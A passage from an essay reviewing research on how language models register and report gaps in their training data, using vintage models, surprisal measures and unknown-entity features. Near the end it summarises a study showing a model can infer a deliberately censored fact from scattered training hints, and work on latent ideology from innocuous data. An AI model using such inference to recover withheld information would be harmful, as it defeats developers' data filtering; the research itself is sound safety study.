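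The question did not specify the parent's race, and the model answered from the position of a white parent. Some Black professors, such as W. E. B. Du Bois, had published widely by 1930, so such a large corpus very likely includes some of their work. If it does, the model was trained on their views but defaulted to the perspective of the most common kind of writer. Repeating the question on behalf of a Black parent would help test this, but Polay and colleagues do not report doing so. They quote only a few answers and do not report how often each kind of answer occurred.

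After talkie's release, the team added a filter that hides some answers behind a notice calling them potentially inappropriate. Polay and colleagues would prefer a notice saying that the content is probably incomplete and at best a narrow perspective. Their warning is more accurate, because hiding an offensive answer doesn't supply the missing views. Farr also recalls asking two of talkie's makers, five months before the release, how they would acknowledge gaps in the corpus, and says they considered the question outside their current scope.

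Specifying the speaker helps. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of the person or source whose answer is required. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and the model must answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had acted first, by founding the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an official British report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. A model that fills gaps with the dominant account would tend to choose that answer.

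On questions that ask for a passage from a particular viewpoint, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored highest, with 71.7 on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Talkie's chat version scored 33, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the questions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 68 to 54, so it had been using them.

The researchers also measured the probability that open models assigned to the authentic answers and to several wrong ones. Talkie's base version ranked the authentic answer first on 25% of the questions that ask for a passage. Models first trained on modern text did so on 15% or less, and some did worse than chance. Their errors tended towards the present because they assigned higher probabilities to answers in modern prose than to authentic ones. Talkie did best on this measure but poorly when it had to write, which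 suggests it learned more about the period than its conversation shows.

Stronger models fail by exaggerating. They put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where they don't belong, and they can make female characters too pious. In work on cultural erasure published in 2025, Rida Qadri and colleagues distinguish omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. The forestry answers are an example of omission, and the overly pious women are an example of simplification. Here, too, models have some of the knowledge by default. Reasoning models chose the authentic answer over their own poor one 71% to 84% of the time, but they had to be shown the authentic answer first.

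*Chronologic* relies mostly on published writing, and Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that this favours elite experience. They deliberately added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books printed in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. But a model could get a perfect score and still produce nothing accurate about people who never published.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, looked for the influence of the present by giving six models 702 passages about the weather, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000. Climate historians had already rated the months described from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) against a local historical baseline, so the models' errors could be measured exactly. Relative to these ratings, the models' estimates drifted upwards by between 0.13 points per century for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The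 effect is consistent but small, since the year of a passage explains only 1% to 5% of the variation in a model's errors, and the typical error was well over a point.

The paper's figures by century show that all six models' estimates were too cold on average in every century before 1800, although its title suggests that models make the past too warm. For 1900 to 1949, all six were too warm, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Applying today's climate to the past would have made the sixteenth-century estimates too warm. The errors look more like the result of a rough historical account in which winters used to be hard and the world has warmed since.

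Creanga and Dinu favour the view that models apply a present-day expectation whatever the date of the passage. Their main evidence is that removing years and phrases such as *Anno Domini* from the passages hardly changed the drift in the four models they retested. However, they left in old spellings such as *schney* for *Schnee* (snow), which also reveal a passage's age. The models may well have recognised roughly when a text was written and filled in the weather they associated with that period.

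### Silence read as "nothing happened"

A test with aerial and satellite pictures comes closer to showing that models treat gaps in the record as evidence. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models whether pictures showed buildings damaged by a disaster. They kept the pictures the same but began some requests by naming a place.

| Place named in the request | Real damage detected | False alarms |
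|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 7.4% |
| The actual place, which had a disaster | 72.7% | 12.6% |
| A different place with no well-known disaster | 54.5% | 2.5% |

The study is mainly about false alarms, but the last row is relevant to how models treat gaps in the record. When given the name of a place not known for disasters, 26 of the 27 models missed more of the damage they were shown. They may have taken the lack of any remembered disaster as a sign that none had happened, or an unremarkable name may simply suggest an unremarkable scene. Comparing places that the news covers closely with places it rarely mentions would help to separate these explanations, because a lack of reported disasters is good evidence only where coverage is close. Chen and colleagues did not make that comparison, but they warn that models may under-report real damage in places with no famous disaster in their past.

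Missing complaints could also distort models' judgments of governments. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with an expert index. Each model rated at least 71% of the countries as less free than the experts did, and the gap was largest for the countries with the freest press. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries publish plenty of criticism of their own press, while authoritarian governments suppress it. A model would then be treating a lack of recorded complaints as a lack of problems, just as it might with London servants. They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one also fits. A model that bunched its ratings in the lower middle of the scale would underrate the freest countries most, whatever its corpus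 contained.

A model's estimate of deaths in war can depend on the language of the question. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 about casualties in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish–Kurdish one. Its estimates were 27% lower in the attacker's language, plus or minus 11 points. As with the Chinese and English answers about China's leaders, missing knowledge alone cannot explain the difference. The result comes from a single model that is now several years old.

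A model that gives a lower estimate is not denying that an event happened. Attacks that few people reported would be a good place to look for denials, and there are many of them. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) cites a finding by Weidmann that only 28.5% of the deadly events insurgents initiated in Afghanistan in 2008 reached the international news. At that rate, someone who thought an attack was 50% likely should still think it about 42% likely after finding no international report of it. A model trained mainly on such news would be claiming far more than its record supports if it answered that no attack took place.

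Controlled tests of whether models wrongly deny that a record exists are hard to find, but Waddington came across one case while checking the history of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. ChatGPT pointed to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and Waddington found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. The first answer rules out the simplest explanation for the denial, that the system had no access to the reference. Asking a model about a few hundred minor diary entries, mixed with invented ones, would show how often it answers "never" when it should answer "I don't know".

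## Whether models register that a subject is outside their training

A model that wrongly answers "never" about an obscure diary entry may still give the real entry a higher probability than an invented one. Researchers can look for this difference by feeding the model real and invented events and comparing the surprisal, without having it write anything. Chen and colleagues did this with their model of Classical Chinese.

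### Real and invented history

The model has 318 million parameters and was trained on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholars and officials until the early twentieth century. Chen and colleagues wrote three groups of 92 prompts about real, invented and half-invented events set between the Zhou dynasty and the Qing. In one real event, the general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi. In an invented one, the emperor Taizong sends a general to conquer the Arab Empire. The half-invented prompts add a fictional act to a real event. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, which really happened, and then presents the art of flying.

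Mean perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the half-invented ones, or roughly 5, 6 and 7 bits per token. Memorized sentences can't explain this, because no complete prompt about a real event occurs in the corpus more than once. Parts of the prompts do recur, such as the phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi, which occurs 40 times, while the phrase for conquering the Arabs never occurs. The model had apparently learned which people, places and acts go together in the corpus.

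Chen and colleagues suggest that half-invented events scored highest because a familiar name creates an expectation, which the rest of the sentence then violates. They may be right, but "the art of flying" would be an improbable phrase no matter who presented it. A better test would be a sentence about Su Shi with a false but ordinary detail, such as a posting to the wrong province.

The averages also hide a good deal of overlap between real and invented events, so no single perplexity threshold would separate them. An invented prompt in which a star falls on the capital and turns into a giant had a perplexity of 21.7, lower than the 27.1 for a real campaign against the Turks. Chinese chronicles report many omens, so an invented omen can resemble them more closely than a real battle does.

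The form of a question can matter as much as its subject. The bare question "What is the internet?" had a perplexity of about 4,300, while a question about artificial intelligence in the classical form "Someone asked: what is...? The answer:" had a perplexity of only 65. In the same form, a question about outer space had a perplexity of 29.5, slightly below the average for real history. The Chinese term for outer space is an old compound meaning literally "great void", and the model continued with metaphysics. A subject entirely outside a corpus can still produce low surprisal if people used its name for something else.

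Chen and colleagues then checked whether the model expressed doubt in its writing. They generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These phrases appeared at a rate of 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. This is probably because courtiers in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving detailed advice, so the model learned to associate the formula with the kinds of question that courtiers answered.

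Chen and colleagues call this reversal only suggestive, because the two percentages are averages over seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent. Counting phrases is also crude, since it can't separate a narrator's doubt from a character's. The finding that perplexity and expressions of doubt changed differently during training is safer. On a small set of prompts, the perplexity of invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 times that of real ones. Expressions of doubt on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

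They repeated both tests on seven older models, four English and three Japanese. Perplexities are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Parameters | Real events | Invented | Half-invented | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 31.3 | 74.7 | 132.8 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, English | 124 million | 26.6 | 45.1 | 68.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
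| GPT-2, English | 355 million | 16.4 | 34.4 | 53.2 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2, English | 774 million | 12.0 | 29.7 | 45.4 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2, English | 1.56 billion | 10.2 | 25.7 | 39.5 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna, Japanese | 110 million | 251.8 | 138.3 | 136.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna, Japanese | 336 million | 122.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna, Japanese | 1.3 billion | 38.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

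Six of the eight models, counting the original, gave real events a clearly lower perplexity than invented ones. The exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models. In English, the gap widened with model size, which suggests that larger models register unfamiliar events more strongly.

No model expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. The largest GPT-2 model continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with 6.6 billion people. But this part of the test used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions in English, and five of each in Japanese, so it could have detected only a large difference.

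All eight models are tiny by current standards, and none had any post-training. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model will not learn to say "I don't know" from predicting text alone. The results fit that conclusion, but a much larger base model might behave differently. Post-trained assistants do sometimes say "I don't know", and the question for them is whether saying so is connected to the internal signal.

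### Events after the cutoff

Real events from after a vintage model's cutoff allow a fairer test than invented events, which can be odd in ways unrelated to the training record. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and gave them to TypewriterLM, their model trained on English text up to 1913. Levine and colleagues had already tried the same approach on talkie.

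TypewriterLM's base version had an average surprisal of 1.24 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones, a 30% increase. The increase for talkie was 41%. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise over the same centuries. The vintage models' surprisal began to climb shortly before their cutoffs, probably because people go on writing about an event for decades, so a corpus that ends in 1913 has much less about 1910 than about 1860.

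Part of the increase comes from the wording. The score covers the year as well as the description, and a date such as 1969 is rare in books printed before 1913, whatever happened in that year. Names of new machines and new countries have the same effect. These clues are legitimate when the corpus is missing the future, since new words are part of what it lacks. They would not help with the London servants, who would have complained about wages and meals in the same words their employers used in letters.

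Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they knew of each event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could describe and date correctly, and had Gemini grade the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information beyond what the question already contained. The looser standard did not require the right year.

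| Model | Events before the cutoff: strict | Loose | Events after the cutoff: strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, larger post-training set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, post-trained | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM, cutoff 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A score near zero after the cutoff shows little if the model also scores near zero before it, as TimeCapsuleLLM does. TypewriterLM could describe and date only about one in sixteen events from its own period, yet its average surprisal clearly separates that period from later years. Surprisal therefore reflects some exposure to a subject even when the model can't give a correct answer about it.

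The rare correct answers about later years come from contamination. TypewriterLM said that a conference in Washington established the International Labour Organization in 1919. It also said that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the Czechoslovakia answer to a series of reports on American minerals, which their filter had dated by the series' first year, 1882. Asked about the New Deal, talkie gave the correct year, 1933, but described a bill for "a national economic council", which is not how the New Deal began.

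Most of the other answers about later events scored zero, and the grading doesn't show why. A plain "no" is a natural answer to the question, but it scores zero, as does an invented story or a restatement of the question. Luo and colleagues did not count these separately, so their test measures leaked knowledge but not how often a vintage model admits ignorance.

TypewriterLM's post-training probably didn't encourage such admissions. To keep modern language out, Luo and colleagues took the answers from historical documents and had a model write a question for each one. Nearly every example therefore pairs a question with an answer, so a model trained on them has little opportunity to learn that some questions have no answer.

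### Surprisal as a measure of sources

Liu's tests of Lüshi-1840 show more precisely what a rise in surprisal measures. The model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 books selected as pre-1840 works. Liu's main test text is the annals in a draft history of the Qing dynasty, which scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals cover 1645 to 1911 year by year. Liu scored every passage with Lüshi-1840 and with Qwen2.5-7B, a modern general-purpose model, and divided the first score by the second.

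| Years described | Lüshi-1840, bits per character | Qwen2.5-7B, bits per character | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1645–1735 | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.99 |
| 1736–1820 | 4.06 | 4.36 | 0.93 |
| 1821–1840 | 4.67 | 4.32 | 1.08 |
| 1841–1911 | 6.11 | 4.60 | 1.33 |

Lüshi-1840 and Qwen both have higher surprisal for 1645–1735 than for 1736–1820, so at least part of Lüshi-1840's half-bit difference comes from the passages themselves. Without the comparison, that difference could suggest a gap in Lüshi-1840's corpus. The ratio of Lüshi-1840's surprisal to Qwen's is 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, making it 1.38 times as high after the cutoff. Replacing Qwen with any of four other modern models gives almost the same result.

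But the rise begins too early. The ratio is 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 by the end of the dynasty. Liu attributes this to the court chronicles that dominate the model's Qing material. Officials compiled each reign's chronicle after the reign ended and produced the one for 1821–1850 only in 1856, so a collection of books written before 1840 lacks the court's account of the previous twenty years. This is a structural omission, like the late entries in the plantation registers, and it was detectable from surprisal but not from the official cutoff.

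Liu tested the explanation by training smaller models with 294 million parameters. One learned from the same corpus as Lüshi-1840, and another from that corpus plus 34 million characters of later material, more than half of it court records. The addition made the corpus only 2.7% larger but lowered the rise after 1840 from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models had almost the same surprisal for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

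An earlier version of the extended corpus, which was accidentally missing the court records for 1821 to 1861, provided another check. The model trained on it had surprisal 5% to 10% higher than the corrected model's for the 1820s to the 1850s, and about the same for every other decade. This is strong evidence that the measure responds to particular sources.

It responds to them because the draft history drew heavily on the same court records. About 17% of the six-character sequences in its passages on events up to 1820 also occur in the training text of the 1840 model, against 2% to 4% for events from the 1850s onwards. Style also matters, because learning from Qing official prose made more of it easier to predict. Liu trained a third small model without any book labelled as Qing, and its surprisal on events after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the small 1840 model, though neither corpus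 was meant to cover those years.

Lower surprisal also doesn't mean that a model knows more about the people of a period. Liu had the small models pick a person's courtesy name (a formal name that educated men took as adults) from four options. For people born in 1840 or later, the 1840 model and the extended one were both right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The court records added to the extended model's training data seldom give courtesy names.

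Because this method compares two models, it may miss archival silences that both training corpora share. Qwen works as a reference for the Qing annals because records of the 1850s survive and modern corpora include them. If a historian supplied a newly found letter by a London housemaid, a vintage model and a modern one might both give it high surprisal, because both corpora lack such letters. The ratio of the two surprisals would then be about 1, as it would for a subject that both corpora cover well.

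### Features that mark a name as known or unknown

A model's intermediate calculations may also contain signs that a subject is unfamiliar. As the model processes a token, each layer updates a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B) that later layers use to predict the next token. To interpret this list, researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express it as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some of these features correspond to recognizable concepts.

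Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete simple facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then read the features at the last token of each name, before the model answered.

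For each feature, they took the share of known names it was active on and subtracted the share of unknown names it was active on. The best features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They also tested 283 songs released after the models' cutoff. The unknown-name features were active more often on these songs and the known-name features less often, as expected.

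When Ferrando and colleagues added a large amount of the unknown-name feature to the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training linked refusals to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. This would reconcile the Classical Chinese results with the behaviour of ordinary assistants. Base models register that something is unfamiliar but do not usually say so, and post-training can teach them to.

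*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The pathway that leads to "I don't know" is active by default, and features for known names suppress it. The model can then confabulate when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but it has stored few facts about it. "Sans Souci" would be a good name to test because the palaces at Potsdam and in Haiti have made it familiar. A model might register a question about the murdered colonel as known even if it had learned nothing about him.

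### Whether models use what they register

Strengthening a feature until behaviour changes doesn't prove that the model normally relies on it. Ferrando and colleagues' additions were about twice as large as the entire vector they were changing. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the same features at values that occur on ordinary prompts.

They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown names, strong steering raised Gemma 2 2B's abstention rate from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its natural range, the rate changed by only 1.5 points, within the margin of error.

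They also matched 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each question about an unknown name into its match produced only 12% of that difference, and even this could have been due to chance. The feature indicates unfamiliarity, but by itself it appears to do little to make the model abstain.

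Another of their tests used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state from the end of the common name into the prompt with the rarer name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. So the internal state at that point contains information that helps the model answer, but mostly outside the feature. The test also shows that a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored when the question uses a rare name. This is a practical problem for historians because enslaved people and married women often appear under several names.

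Other internal signals had larger effects, though the pattern differed between models. Che and Li averaged the internal states for known and unknown names separately and took the difference between the averages as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a prompt's position along that direction reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%. The signal was nearly enough to cause abstention, but the model could abstain almost as often without it. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% of the difference and removal eliminated 61%. There may be no single place where a model registers that it doesn't know something.

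In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between detecting that a subject is unfamiliar and acting on that detection. They asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two groups using the model's internal state, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

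Perfect separation is less impressive because many of the invented names look invented. The size of the numbers that represent a name on input, before any computation, was enough to tell real names from invented ones 83% of the time. The model did worse with plausible names, declining only 13% of questions like "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" compared with 40% of questions about obvious inventions such as Karvistan. Gaps in an archive are more like the treaty, because nothing in the wording of a question reveals them.

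Galeone and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why models can detect an invented name but still answer questions about it. The internal direction that separates real from invented names is at about 83 degrees to the direction that produces a refusal, so moving along the first barely changes the model's position along the second. Steering the model with a mixture of the two directions raised refusals for plausible invented names from 13% to 60%, and caused only one wrong refusal among 55 questions about real things. But Llama 3.2 1B has a similar angle and declined every question about an invented name in a small test, so the angle can't be the whole explanation. Differences in post-training may account for the rest.

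Neither of these studies tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and Galeone and colleagues' question sets are small. Still, the results suggest that a model may answer confidently even when it has registered a name as unfamiliar, and that an "I don't know" isn't enough to identify which internal signal, if any, produced it.

### When nobody names the missing subject

All of these signals depend on someone putting the subject into the prompt. Chen and colleagues wrote the invented events, Liu supplied the annals, and Ferrando and colleagues' features activate at the end of a name. A request for a general account of Japanese schoolgirls in wartime factories doesn't include Setsuko S.'s name, so an unknown-name feature has nothing to respond to. The answer is unlikely to raise surprisal either, because a model generates tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability.

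The same is true of a request to describe a London household in 1750. An answer that gave only the employers' view would use phrases common in the record, so its surprisal would be low throughout. Even a direct question about what housemaids thought of their employers uses familiar words, so it might register as a subject the model knows well.

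## The argument that a model cannot see what its record excludes

Surprisal cannot flag a subject that nobody mentions, but some critics go further and hold that a model can never recognize what its record leaves out. Polay and colleagues write that models "cannot represent perspectives or facts outside of the dataset". Critics rarely set out the reasoning behind such statements, but it goes roughly like this:

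1. A model's concepts come from its training corpus.
2. A structural omission leaves no trace in that corpus.
3. To recognize an omission, a model needs either a trace of what is missing or a concept of it.
4. Therefore a model cannot recognize a structural omission in its own corpus.

If the argument is sound, prompting and training can at best teach a model to repeat a stock statement about missing voices. Neither more text of the same kind nor a larger model would help.

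### The widows and the missing word

The best support for the argument comes from two writers who were writing about people rather than machines. In *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, Spivak (1988) asks whether historians can recover what the subaltern thought. She takes the term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci and uses it for those furthest from power, such as illiterate peasants. Guha and his colleagues were trying to write the history of Indian revolts from the peasants' side. Spivak took their project seriously but doubted that it could recover what the peasants thought, because in the surviving texts the peasant is only "a pointer to an irretrievable consciousness".

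Spivak's main example is sati, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' pyres. British administrators described the widows as victims who needed rescuing, while Indian admirers praised their courage in choosing to die. Both sides said what the widows wanted without any testimony from them. One British general obtained the names of widows who had died with the rulers of Bikaner, but his list gives them in English, as "Sun-ray" or "Comfort". Spivak tried to recover the original of "Comfort" but could not decide between Shanti and Swasti.

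The philosopher Miranda Fricker writes about missing concepts more than missing documents. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006), she argues that unequal power puts some groups at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience, and calls this hermeneutical injustice. The usual example is Carmita Wood, who left her job because of a professor's behaviour before anyone had the term "sexual harassment". She gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and the authorities refused her unemployment insurance. Fürst (2023) explains that even Wood herself struggled to make sense of the experience. Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, says that people can think about or discuss such experiences "only inchoately at best".

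A model trained on office files from those years would be in a worse position than one that lacked servants' letters, because the files would have no missing documents or blank boxes. They would contain Wood's resignation, and perhaps hundreds like it, each with an ordinary-looking reason in the right box.

But neither case establishes the argument's conclusion. Spivak borrows the idea of "measuring silences" from the literary theorist Pierre Macherey. She thinks historians can show how imperial law and scholarship silenced people, but doubts that they can speak for those people. She therefore recognizes an omission without being able to supply what is missing, which the argument says a model could never do. In Wood's case, women planning a public meeting about such treatment needed a name for it, and they made one from two words that everybody already knew.

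### Building a concept from parts

The women's new term is also relevant to the premise that a model's concepts come from its corpus. Nearly all of them do (post-training and prompts add a few more), but a model can combine them, so this limits it less than it seems to. From the words "housemaid", "letter" and "resentful", a model can form the idea of a housemaid's resentful letter, even if the corpus doesn't contain one.

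An experiment with computer code gives some idea of how far related material can make up for what is missing. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus from which the programming language Rust had been filtered out. Of the Rust code it wrote when tested, 17.6% compiled, meaning that the software that turns code into a working program accepted it, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Rust has a lot in common with other languages, and some Rust may have slipped through the filter, so the 17.6% does not come entirely from inference.

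The researchers then trained both models on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, and the gap shrank from 27 points to about 4 (37.4% against 41.1%). The filtered model had evidently already learned most of what it needed to pick up Rust quickly. A model that has read a lot about households might learn just as quickly from servants' letters, but only if those letters still exist, as the Rust text did.

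The other two premises are true of only some omissions. Omissions can be divided into those that somebody has described, those that have left traces nobody has put together, and those that have neither been described nor left traces.

### Omissions that somebody has described

A modern corpus contains much writing about its own gaps. *"Can the Subaltern Speak?" in Plain English* (2023) reports that Google Scholar listed nearly 34,000 citations of Spivak's essay by March 2023. No single corpus includes all of those works, but a large model has certainly been trained on many statements that colonial archives hold little evidence of what peasant women thought.

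A model can know that the widows' testimony existed without knowing what it said, just as a reader can learn of a lost book from a medieval library's catalogue. Recognizing an omission may well require a trace or a concept of what is missing, but a description supplies the concept, so the argument fails for omissions that have been described.

Sometimes one part of a corpus describes what another part leaves out. Fricker's *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2017) discusses work by Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd on illness. They argue that most ill people can describe their experience well enough in everyday terms, but that these descriptions play little or no role in clinical decisions. A corpus of medical journals would lack these descriptions unless it also included patients' writing from the web, and even then the journals might dominate the model's answers.

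This kind of knowledge depends on which gaps scholars chose to write about. But a model trained on hundreds of studies of such gaps might learn what sort of people tend to leave few written records, and apply that to a group no scholar has studied.

Vintage models offer a way to tell recitation from inference. Guha, Trouillot and Spivak all wrote long after 1930, so talkie cannot have learned about silences from them unless their work leaked into its corpus. If it produced, unprompted, the remark that the servants' side of a story was missing, the idea would have to come from an older writer or from the model's own inference. If the developers released the corpus, researchers could search it for similar remarks by older writers.

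### Traces that nobody has put together

Many structural omissions leave traces. The overseer who waited until each child's first birthday to record the child would have a register with no infant deaths, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew how many infants died in those years. Hostile records also contain traces of the people they leave out, which is why reading against the grain works.

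Polay and colleagues offer their own examples, writing that historians have mapped enslaved people's lives from colonial ledgers and reconstructed Indigenous histories partly from the margins of colonial documents. Once transcribed, ledgers and margins can go into a training corpus like any other text. Polay and colleagues also say a model lacks the expertise to interpret such absences. That may be true of talkie, but it is a claim about skill, which better training could improve.

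Grammar is the easiest area in which to test whether models learn from traces, because researchers can remove every sentence of a given type from a corpus and test models trained on the rest. *Under the Influence* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days". The models could still handle such phrases because related ones remained in the corpus.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing an example of it. They trained small, 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia and estimated how much each sentence contributed to the models' knowledge of 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that displayed it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.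 One pattern governs the choice between "themselves" and "itself" after a subject with a clause inside it, as in "patients who can sell some couch". The indirect evidence for it included a much simpler sentence about ESPN personalities who "portray themselves".

They then removed the 60,000 sentences and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar vocabulary. The direct examples stayed in the corpus throughout, so the test shows that models rely on indirect evidence, but not that indirect evidence alone would be enough.

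Grammar is also a favourable case because a rule of agreement affects a large share of all written sentences, whereas a housemaid's opinion of her employer affects very few of her employer's. Even within grammar, the results are mixed. *Under the Influence* mentions a study in which models learned from direct examples, such as a word followed by "loves herself", but failed to generalize from indirect ones.

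### Inferring a withheld fact from scattered hints

A model may use traces to predict text without being able to report what they imply together. In an early experiment, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can report this in *Connecting the Dots*. Their safety concern was that a model might infer a dangerous fact from hints left in a corpus after developers censor the fact itself.

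Researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each. Every statement gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement identified the coded city. During testing, the prompt included none of these statements, and the model could not write out any reasoning. When asked which city a code name stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time. It also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

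In another task, the models saw only the results of individual coin tosses and had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 tosses to establish with 90% confidence. Their answers were not very accurate, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell from the probabilities a model gave which of the two coins it had trained on.

In the task most like an archival silence, two hidden rules turned numbers into other numbers. The task used no code names, and nothing in the training text indicated that there were any rules, or how many. The models' answers about the rules were better than chance but poor. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

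These results count against the claim that a model cannot go beyond what its documents state. But GPT-3.5's training record already contained a great deal about Paris. The experiment hid only the connection between Paris and a code name, then supplied thousands of consistent statements from which the model could infer it. Few archives contain that many clues about one housemaid, and those clues may point to something the model's record doesn't describe anywhere.

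Later work has found similar inferences. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to pick the risky option in a series of choices and could then report that they favored risk. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models absorb more from a source when other training examples agree with it than when they contradict it. A model could learn in this way to distrust employers' accounts of servants, but only if its corpus contained facts that contradicted those accounts.

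A model can also learn a whole outlook from very little text. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained a model on either left-leaning or right-leaning answers to 200 dry economics questions. Its answers on subjects far from economics then leaned the same way. This should worry historians, because the model could presumably fill in the rest of the outlook only by drawing on the many people in its corpus who hold it. Given a few remarks by a housemaid, it might fill in the rest of her outlook with the opinions of whichever well-recorded group she most resembled.

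Models do much worse when the hints are few. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which models could say who a person's closest friend was and when that friend was born, but failed when asked directly for the birth date of the person's closest friend. This happened even when they got 97% of the single facts right. Pretraining on text that combined such facts helped with new questions about the people in that text, but never with questions about anyone else. People who barely appear in the record are the least likely to be covered by such text.

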